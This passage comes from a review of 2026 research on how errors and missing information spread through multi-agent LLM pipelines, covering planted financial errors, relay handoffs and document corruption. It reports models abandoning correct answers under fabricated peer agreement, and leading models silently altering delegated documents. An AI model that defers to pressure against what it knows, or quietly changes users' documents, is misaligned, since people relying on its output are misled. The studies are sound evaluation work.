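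The combined effect of the executor and critic also depended on which model was the planner. When GPT-4o was the planner, accuracy on AGIEval rose from 60% after the planning stage to 84% at the end. With Claude as planner, it rose from 87% to 89%. In the three combinations with Gemini as planner, the executor and critic together raised the number of correct answers by one, out of 789 questions.

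Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, because most final errors start there. The scoring rule exaggerates the planner's role, because it counts an error against the planner whenever the planner is wrong and nobody fixes the answer. A question that is too hard for all three models therefore always counts against whichever model went first.

Barrak also attributes large gains over simpler pipelines to structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a validated, consistent format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude as planner was already right on 96% of these questions, compared with 54% when it answered them alone. The planner receives nothing from other agents, so most of the gain appeared before the first handoff. A difference in the prompt or the answer format could explain that part of the gain.

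### From a false number to a conclusion

Barrak's agents passed on answers to a fixed question, but in many pipelines each agent turns its input into something new, which can make an error harder to recognise. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this with four agents that analyse companies' financial filings. A researcher extracts figures, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without access to the filings. The paper appeared at a workshop on agent failures at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

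Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with a report on Boeing. The researcher gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise that did not happen. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

In the experiment, software altered 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then tried to detect the errors in each agent's output in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

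| Output checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the program | Flagged by either |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% | 76% |

Singh and Pawar say that the remaining 24% survived undetected in the final report. But some of these errors may have gone unflagged because they had already dropped out of the text. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92% of the planted errors were still in the analyst's output, but only 66% were in the writer's and 61% in the reviewer's.

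Four other models also looked for the errors in the researcher's output, where the errors should be easiest to find. Each model caught between 51% and 87% of them. All four did better with percentages than with dollar amounts. A percentage that is ten points off can look absurd, but a large company's costs can be overstated by 15% and still look plausible, so the error can only be found by checking the filing.

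Singh and Pawar next put a check, or "gate", at every handoff. A program compared the numbers with reference values and attached a correction to any that were wrong. They report that an error had a 24.6% chance of escaping the first gate, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They conclude that an error is nearly impossible to correct once it is part of a narrative.

The 89.3% figure is misleading. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that all three percentages are out of 346, but most of the errors were already gone by the third gate. The table converts the reported percentages into counts, and its last column assumes that each gate caught only errors still in the text.

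| Handoff | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Reported chance of escape | Chance of escape if still in the text |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher to analyst | 335 | 261 | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 243 | 179 | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 85 | 37 | 89.3% | 56% |

Errors in the writer's prose were still the hardest to catch, but the gate found almost half of them. The detection test supports the lower figure, because a similar program flagged 65% of the planted errors in the writer's text when no earlier gate had removed any.

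Overall, the gates cut the share of planted errors that reached the final report from 61% to 16%, and raised the share of reports with no planted error from 19% to 69%. With a single check at the end, 58% of the errors remained. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, their final check could only detect errors, with no agent left to correct them, so the comparison does not isolate timing. A final check that sent the report back for correction might have done much better.

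Catching an error also did not always fix it. The first gate flagged 75% of the errors, but 70% of them were still in the analyst's output. In a third of the cases that any gate caught, the agents eventually removed the false number without replacing it with the right one. Like the checking layer of Xie and colleagues, the program depended on a reliable source of correct information.

### Chains that reduce errors

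Counting how many planted errors survive can't show whether agents improve the rest of the text. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, used a measure that can go up or down. They had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using a set of reference facts and a model judge. If *h*₁ is the average score of the first answer and *h*ₙ that of the last, the amplification factor is

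*h*ₙ / *h*₁

A chain amplified unsupported content if its factor is above 1 and reduced it if the factor is below 1. In 250 three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. In 250 two-model chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84.

Some of the reduction came from cutting material. The researchers matched claims between one answer and the next and found that the later model had corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. It had also spoiled or needlessly removed 4% that were right. Factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could look up documents had a higher unsupported-content score than the chain (0.352) but also higher accuracy (0.815).

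The averages published for the main result imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so the score might fall along the chain just because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. Jamshidi and colleagues also compared all six possible orders. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.26 and 0.27, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33. The last model therefore affects the final score, but position matters too, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first.

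The attenuation is consistent with the results of Singh and Pawar. A model that has learned about photosynthesis in training can detect a false claim about it in another model's answer, but its training is much less likely to have covered a particular company's costs in a particular year. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven models but report no results from them, so their evidence covers only the models' own mistakes in short chains.

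### Predicting how far an error will spread

Testing every possible fault in a large system would take many runs. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a fault's effect on a whole system from measurements of its individual agents. Their method, REPA, starts with pairs of runs, one normal and one with an error. A judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much the error changed each agent's input and output. It gives separate ratings for four types of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevant material.

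For each agent, REPA then fits two matrices to these ratings:

*x*ᵢₙ = *A f*

*x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ

Here *f* lists the changes in everything that feeds into the agent, including other agents' messages. The matrix *A* describes how those changes alter the agent's input, and *M* describes how the altered input changes its output. Each matrix can also describe one type of error turning into another, as when a false fact leads the agent to invent supporting details. The predicted change in one agent's output becomes part of *f* for the next agent.

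With a single type of error and two agents in a row, if the first agent passes on 80% of a change and the second passes on 50%, an initial change of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 in the final output. If the error can reach the last agent by several routes, REPA adds up the contributions from each.

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six arrangements: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ranked the test conditions by susceptibility, the change in the final output relative to the size of the planted error. The predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error without accounting for the agents in between, reached 0.47.

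REPA predicted the size of each change only slightly better than direct regression did, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The judge model had an unfair advantage because its instructions included details of the planted error and told it to ignore them.

The planted facts reduced accuracy far more when every agent received them. An error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about two to four points. A more accurate model was not necessarily more robust. The largest Qwen model had the highest accuracy without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the false fact. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy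 fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

REPA can also trace a fault back to its source. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, a version of the method identified that agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent that had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because a fault also changes the agents downstream of it.

In another test, REPA chose one agent to receive documents from a search. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over the same system without search, and token use rose by 16%. These runs contained no planted errors, so the gain mostly shows that the documents were useful. A better comparison is with giving the same documents to every agent. REPA used 55% to 60% as many tokens as that approach. It was four points more accurate with one model, two points less accurate with another, and more than two points less accurate with the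 third. Choosing the agent with REPA therefore mainly reduced token use.

### Messages that arrive incomplete

Zhou and colleagues tested messages with missing content, like the summary in the pump purchase, and other communication faults, such as late, corrupted or lost messages. They did more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, and 15,882 of the planned faults took effect. The task failed in 80% of those cases.

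Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% failed silently, with no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong. The figure was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. A message that never arrives can make the next agent stop or time out, but a shortened message can still look complete. The researchers caused these failures, so the percentages don't indicate how often messages lose content in practice. Some of the silent failures may have become noticeable later in the run.

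Agents completed tasks despite the faults mainly when the information had another way to reach the agent that needed it. Agents in a flat arrangement, with no fixed sequence or hierarchy, completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% in each of the sequential and hierarchical arrangements. Almost all of this advantage appeared when the fault was in handing evidence to an agent that had to check it or make a decision. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5%.

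Zhou and colleagues also tested a safeguard that recovers missing evidence. It worked only if a sound copy remained within reach.

### Why agents accept bad input

Some agents accept errors because they have no way to find them. The reviewer in the financial pipeline could check only whether the report was internally consistent. But models can also give up correct answers they reached on their own.

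*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) found that messages from peers turned a model's correct answers into wrong ones 44% to 98% of the time. The peers existed only as text in the prompt. In the main test, this text contained persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, attributed to three named models, followed by a statement that all three agreed. The rates therefore show the effect of a unanimous, persuasive group, which is a harder test than most handoffs.

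How often a model gave in to its peers depended on how many of them were wrong and on whether the prompt presented their messages as text from the user, the model's own earlier output, or the result of a tool. When most peers were wrong, the rate differed by 47.5 percentage points depending on the presentation. One peer that argued for the right answer reduced the rate by 54 to 73 points.

Researchers disagree about the cause of this deference. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes it largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards a model for responses people like, and argues that this training discourages confrontation and dissent. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern in four families of base models, which have not been through RLHF, and they conclude that the later training reduces the problem somewhat.

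They also copied internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from a run without peer pressure into a run with it. At the right layers, this restored 96% of the probability of a correct answer that had been lost under pressure. Further tests suggested that the pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than switching on a separate tendency to agree. If so, the model still has the knowledge, and a system designer may be able to bring it out by including a dissenting agent.

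*The Cost of Consensus* also argues that messages from peers can impair reasoning in ways other than conformity. Models can be sensitive to extra text in the prompt, and the procedure for reaching a consensus can itself fail. The relative importance of these causes, including conformity, varies by model.

Barrak's results show that agents often reject wrong answers passed to them. Claude as executor replaced about half of the wrong answers it received and rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. It saw only one earlier answer, not the agreement of a group. The contagion experiments of Xie and colleagues are consistent with this, since a plain false claim spread much less than one with an official-sounding phrase attached.

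### Planted errors, natural errors and model judges

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. A program that changes one figure leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so a total may no longer match its parts. The changes are also often large. Singh and Pawar tested none below 5%, and their gates, which allowed a difference of 2%, would have missed changes smaller than that.

In other respects, natural errors are easier to spot than planted ones. Some come in the kind of long or badly formatted response that MAKER discarded, while a planted error usually sits in fluent text that is otherwise correct.

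Natural errors also tend to occur on questions models find hard, so the next agent is likely to make the same mistake. This is one reason the stages after Gemini gained almost nothing in Barrak's pipeline. Planted errors fall on easy and hard questions alike, so experiments that use them can overestimate how often agents correct each other's real mistakes.

Using models as judges adds further uncertainty. Yu and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, by having GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 rate the same 200 pairs of outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the GPT and Claude ratings agreed at 0.93 on false facts and 0.75 on invented content. DeepSeek's ratings agreed with the other two models' combined ratings at 0.87 on false facts but only 0.60 on invented content. Even close agreement might partly reflect mistakes that all three models share. The 0.84 correlation is based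 on ratings from an earlier scoring procedure, which this check doesn't cover.

Barrak's repair figures and Singh and Pawar's survival rates avoid this problem because they come from comparing outputs with an answer key or known numbers. Jamshidi and colleagues' scores depend partly on a model judge, and also on how complete the reference facts are, since a true claim that matches none of them counts as unsupported.

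## Experiments on what is lost when work is handed over

A handoff can lose something the task needs even when no agent makes a mistake. When agents took over interrupted programming tasks, the main harm was extra work, because they could still inspect the code and rerun the tests. The harm was greater when work passed through many agents and each had only what the previous one had written. In one experiment, the eighth agent in a chain usually did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

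### Taking over unfinished code

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what is lost in a single handoff. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and had a Qwen model start on each one. They interrupted it at up to three points per task: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted tasks.

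A second agent then took over. In all four conditions, it received the original task and the code as the first agent had left it. In three of them, it also received some history: the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for items such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (the second agent's actions and their results).

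| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Code only | 46%, 99 events | 43%, 49 events | 34%, 175 events |
| Code and full trace | 52%, 41 events | 49%, 21 events | 49%, 73 events |
| Code and summary | 51%, 53 events | 44%, 33 events | 44%, 123 events |
| Code and structured note | 51%, 55 events | 44%, 39 events | 45%, 125 events |

The summaries and structured notes reduced the number of events by 20% to 46%, and the full trace reduced it by 57% to 59%. Success rose less. Either kind of note raised it by one to five percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, which could be chance, and by about ten points for Devstral. The full trace helped all three models but made the second agent's first prompt almost nine times as long as the notes did.

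These success rates include 61 cases in which the first agent had already solved the task and the second only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that still needed work, the second agent succeeded 14% to 24% of the time when given only the code and 24% to 28% of the time with the best form of handoff.

Without any history, the second agent had to work out what the first had changed and tried, which it could often do from the code and by rerunning the tests. History helped most after a failed test, because the code alone doesn't show which test failed or why the first agent responded as it did. In those cases, a handoff with history raised success by up to 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral.

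### Evidence that never reaches the model

Information can also disappear before any agent can pass it on. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of Linux activity. They identified five points where the scaffolding around the model can lose evidence: when it delivers a tool's result, when it limits how many steps a worker may take, when it drops older parts of the history, when a worker passes on its findings, and when a run ends.

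At the first of these points, the scaffolding kept only the start of each long result, up to a fixed length. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so there was room for more. Each result listed its fields in a fixed order, so the cuts kept removing the same ones. One list of containers (isolated units of running software) came late in the results and reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while a similar list near the start reached it in 99.3%.

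Evidence also went missing later on. In a separate set of runs with 554 workers, 51% of the workers stopped because they had reached the step limit, and 98 handed on nothing at all. The agent that wrote the diagnosis could not distinguish a worker that had found nothing from one that had not reported its findings. (Agents that talk to each other can also keep a relevant fact to themselves, simply by never raising it.)

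The cuts correlated closely with the agent's mistakes. It diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults correctly when the evidence was in the early list, but at most 24 of 60 when it was in the late one. To test whether the cuts caused the mistakes, Sehgal and colleagues ran the agent with and without them on the same recordings. It named the right process in all 15 runs with the cuts and in 14 of 15 without them, though the cuts led it to make 28% more tool calls. They then reversed the order of the fields, so that the cuts removed the faulty process from every listing. The agent still succeeded every time, with 43% more calls than it needed without cuts. The faulty process was the busiest in the recording, so it also appeared at the top of other tables.

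When a fault is less conspicuous, the agent may have no second way to find the answer. In a recording from a larger system, the agent found one such fault in three of six runs without the cuts and in none of five with them. If the cuts made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in eight, so their effect on accuracy remains uncertain. Other agents could have the same problem, because two of the seven software frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues inspected also cut tool results by position, regardless of content.

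### A field name missing from the instructions

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found handoffs in which the receiving agent had no other way to get missing information. Their benchmark, *AppSci-Bench*, tests whether models can build AI agents for a business. In the set-up they analysed, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and writes instructions for a coding subagent. Each request starts a new conversation, so the subagent sees only those instructions and the files in a shared workspace.

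One task is to build an agent that reviews commercial contracts for breaches of company policy. Each contract arrives in a field called "file_data", which the orchestrator's standing instructions name. In one build, the orchestrator told the subagent only that the document's text would be somewhere in the input. The subagent wrote code that tried three other field names, so the finished agent never read a contract, but it still scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build for the same task, the subagent's instructions mentioned the file data, and the finished agent scored 0.50. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake the first agent for a mediocre reviewer.

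Srivastava and colleagues determined the cause of each such failure by searching the build's records for the exact field name. They recorded a handoff loss if the orchestrator had the name but never included it in its instructions, and a failure to ask if the orchestrator had never obtained it. They recorded a coding mistake if the instructions contained the name and the code was still wrong. This included cases where the name arrived only after the subagent had written the code, so their count of handoff losses is a minimum.

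The first check found handoff losses in 29 of 292 builds, 24 of them in contract review. Only three of the benchmark's seven tasks supply documents in the way this check tests, and the rate for those three was 29 of 126, or 23%. The written specification for contract review had no section on the input format. The specification for summarising customer calls did, and its builds lost the field name only once in 42 attempts. A second check, on the fields that a finished agent must return, found 25 failures, none of which were handoff losses. In 19 of them the orchestrator had never found out which fields the customer wanted, and the other six were coding mistakes.

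Stronger models lost the name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18 builds, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. Contract reviewers whose builders lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest, but part of that gap is probably because the weaker models generally did poorer work. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never lost the name when they did the same tasks in their makers' own coding software, where one agent both reads the specification and writes the code. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so it no longer depends on the orchestrator's paraphrase.

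A text search can easily check for an exact field name, but it can't detect that the orchestrator weakened a business rule by rewording it, or that a requirement is still mentioned but no longer presented as binding.

### A relay of eight agents

A specification file works when someone already has the missing detail. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied knowledge that agents must first work out for themselves. When a note from a real task lacks a fact, the writer may have left it out or never known it. Liu therefore built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, each with a complete list of five to eight facts that a grader can use to check any note.

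One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show which settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move beforehand. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The goal is four completions. The screen shows none of these rules, and the names in every world are made-up words, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

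An agent has one "life" per attempt and scores zero to five marks. Each world comes in 16 versions that share the same rules but differ in layout and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so a memorised series of moves is almost useless and only the rules carry over. For each world, Liu wrote a designer's note that fits all the rules into 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 96% of lives with the note and in less than 1% without it.

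The experiment compares six conditions. Each of the last four has eight lives in sequence, and all four use the same versions of the world in the same order.

| Condition | Who plays | What the player receives | What a note's writer can read |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Solo | One agent, one life | Nothing | No notes |
| Oracle | One agent, one life | The designer's note | No further notes |
| Relay | Eight agents, one life each | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note and the writer's own life |
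| Compaction relay | Eight agents, one life each | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note and the record of every life so far |
| Record relay | Eight agents, one life each | The full record of earlier lives | No notes |
| Memory | One agent, eight lives | Its own full history | No notes |

All six models learned less in the relay than in the memory condition. Over lives five to eight, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 marks in the relay and 4.57 with memory, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 1.94 and 2.52. Liu expresses the loss as a share of what a model gains from its full history:

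(memory − relay) / (memory − solo)

This share was 19% for GPT-6 Astra, 26% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30% to 48% for the other four models. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the relay scored about as well as the memory agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth agent matched the memory agent's score after about two and a half or three lives. Every model scored at least 4.6 marks when given the designer's note, so the relay agents could have used the rules if they had received them.

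The ordinary relay differs from the memory condition in three ways: a new agent plays each life, its knowledge of the past has to fit in 300 characters, and each note draws on the note before it. The other two chains, the record relay and the compaction relay, separate these effects. The difference between memory and the record relay is the loss from changing the agent. The difference between the record relay and the compaction relay is the loss from compressing the record once, and the difference between the compaction relay and the ordinary relay is the loss from compressing it repeatedly. These three losses add up to the total. The table shows them in marks, for the ten worlds where each model lost most.

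| Source of the loss | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss when the new agent had the full record. The new agent did about as well as the original, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was worse at summarising a full record.

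The 70% and 82% figures may be somewhat too high, because choosing the worlds with the largest measured losses also selects for bad luck in the relay runs. New runs on those worlds would tend to score better for that reason alone. On all 56 worlds, where there is no such selection, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61%.

### Why summaries of summaries lose rules

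A note contains what its writer has concluded, but some rules take several lives to work out. In the world with the dials, suppose the lamps are dim and blinking in the first life, and the agent succeeds with the dials at 2 and 4. It writes down those settings, which will be wrong in the next version, and leaves out the lamps because it has no reason to think they matter. The second agent sees different lamps and finds different settings, but it can't compare the two cases without knowing what the first lamps looked like. By the eighth life, the agents have together seen enough to work out the rule, but no single agent has. A writer with the full record can compare all the cases.

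The contents of the notes fit this explanation. In GPT-6.1 Sol's relays, the share of facts that a note stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, then levelled off. A fact that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If a missing fact counts as an error, the harm rate is 11% and the repair rate is 14%. Under the repair-and-harm model, the share of correct facts would then level off at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, close to the observed 50%.

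On the worlds with large losses, only 16% of the claims in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes were true rules, while 18% were false and 65% described events in a single life. When the writers could read the full record, their late notes had 47% of the facts right, compared with 24% in the ordinary relay on the same worlds.

This differs from the pump purchase, where one agent had read the missing clause. In a relay, the full trace may contain enough evidence for a rule that no agent ever knew.

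Changing the writers' instructions had little effect. Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, which raised its score on the ten hardest-hit worlds from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered the score to 1.57. Longer notes helped much more, raising the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because the writers had room to include observations they could not yet explain. The score rose no further at 3,000 characters.

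Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This keeps the next agent's input short, but the summary writer still has to read the whole record. That is easy after eight short games but could be difficult or impossible after months of work.

### Stronger models lose on harder worlds

The loss is largest in worlds where a model needs several lives of evidence to learn the rules. It is smaller when an agent can work out all the rules in one life, because its note only has to state them, and when an agent can't learn the world even with its full history, because there is little to hand over. Stronger models also suffer the loss, because they can learn harder worlds that weaker models can't.

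GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives, 0.62 marks on worlds that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 marks on worlds that took it longer or that it never solved. It lost most in the "machine" worlds, such as the one with the dials, and in the "craft" worlds. The four weaker models learned little about the machine worlds even with memory, so they had less to lose there. They lost most in worlds about tools, care and trade, where the two strongest models lost little.

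The worlds are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work would be the same size. Only 11 of the 323 facts concern exceptions, too few to show whether relays lose exceptions more easily than ordinary rules. The experiment also doesn't let a new agent question an earlier one, which many real systems would allow.

### Twenty edits to one document

Sometimes agents hand over the work itself, as when one agent edits a document and another edits the result. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well documents stay intact through such edits. They tested 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

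Checking thousands of edits by hand would be slow, so Laban and colleagues used edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits, and each edit starts from the result of the previous one.

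A program for each domain compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, then scores each separately. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not. General-purpose similarity measures, including a model acting as judge, missed many of the differences these programs caught.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
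| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% | 55% |

These were the three best models, and by this measure they lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading models mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice.

The averages make the damage look more gradual than it was. Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points in a single trip. These large drops accounted for about 80% of the damage. Because damage varied widely between documents, the average fell more slowly than the product rule would predict. If every round trip had done proportionally as much damage as the first, Claude Opus 4.6 would have finished at 55% instead of 73%.

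Damage also varied widely by domain. Python code was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as music notation. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging it, caused more damage than local changes.

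Longer documents and irrelevant files lowered scores, and the effect grew with the number of edits. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens of document lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 72% to 78%. Tools for reading files, writing them and running code did not help the four GPT models that had them, although the set-up was basic. GPT-5.4 finished at 68% with the tools.

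DELEGATE-52 tests repeated delegation to one model, not cooperation between agents with different roles. Each session starts without the earlier conversation or the original document, so a later session has little chance of restoring lost content. A pipeline that passed on only the latest version would have much the same problem, but one that kept the original and compared each version with it could catch many of these errors. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Philippe Laban calls the benchmark a stress test and cautions that it does not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

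The published results stop at models from early 2026, and there appear to be no scores yet for newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These may well do better, since final scores rose from 15% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

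## Experiments on expertise divided among agents

Agents in a discussion can question each other and object, unlike an agent reading a note. In experiments, though, groups of agents often made poor use of what their best-informed member knew, or settled on an answer before anyone mentioned the facts that would have changed it. In puzzles, making every agent disclose its facts at the start mostly solved the problem of settling too early. There is less evidence from professional work, and most of it comes from medicine.

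### One expert in a team of four

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave AI teams three tasks that psychologists use to study human teamwork. In NASA Moon Survival, the team ranks 15 items by how much they would help a crew survive after crash-landing on the Moon. Lost at Sea involves a similar ranking after a yacht fire, and in Student Body President the team ranks four candidates. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions, so an item ranked third that should be first adds two.

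One of the four agents, the expert, received the information behind the correct ranking. Each agent first answered alone. They then shared their answers, talked for four rounds, taking turns in random order, and answered again. The majority answer became the team's. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. The table shows average errors.

| Task | Expert alone | Four experts | One expert, named | One expert, unnamed |
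| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Moon Survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion alone did little or no harm. Errors rose when three of the four agents lacked the expert's information.

Pappu and colleagues split the team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is the part that disappears when the team is told who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is the part that remains. Naming the expert removed almost none of the shortfall on the two survival tasks and somewhat under half of it on the election task.

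The instructions that named the expert told agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. On Moon Survival, an automated search for better wording produced a prompt that described copying the expert exactly as the safest strategy. That prompt reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6.

### What the 41% shortfall measures

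Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. These teams combined different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some cases. Nobody received special information, so the expert on each question was whichever model got it right. The relative synergy gap compares the team with a perfect user of its members' knowledge:

(share of questions at least one member got right − team's accuracy) / share at least one member got right

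On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at least one team member was right 47.5% of the time, but the team as a whole was right 28% of the time, which is 41% lower.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | At least one member right | Gap, unnamed | Gap, named |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
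| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but those figures come from the runs in which teams were not told. For the runs in which they were told, the same formula gives the shortfalls in the last column, 3.7% to 24.2%.

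Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is failing to defer to a known expert, and the survival tasks support this. But on four of the five benchmarks, naming the expert closed between two fifths and four fifths of the gap, so failing to identify the expert mattered a great deal. A working system couldn't close the gap this way, because the researchers used the answer key to decide whom to name.

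No single model reached the yardstick in the formula either. Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four benchmarks, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions. The gap was larger on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini worked with three weaker models and the team scored 10.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

Discussion also beat a simple vote on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 14% with a vote and 28% with discussion. GPT-5 answered 29% of the questions correctly and the other three models 12.5% to 15%, so the others probably switched to GPT-5's answers fairly often.

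### Compromise, team size and sabotage

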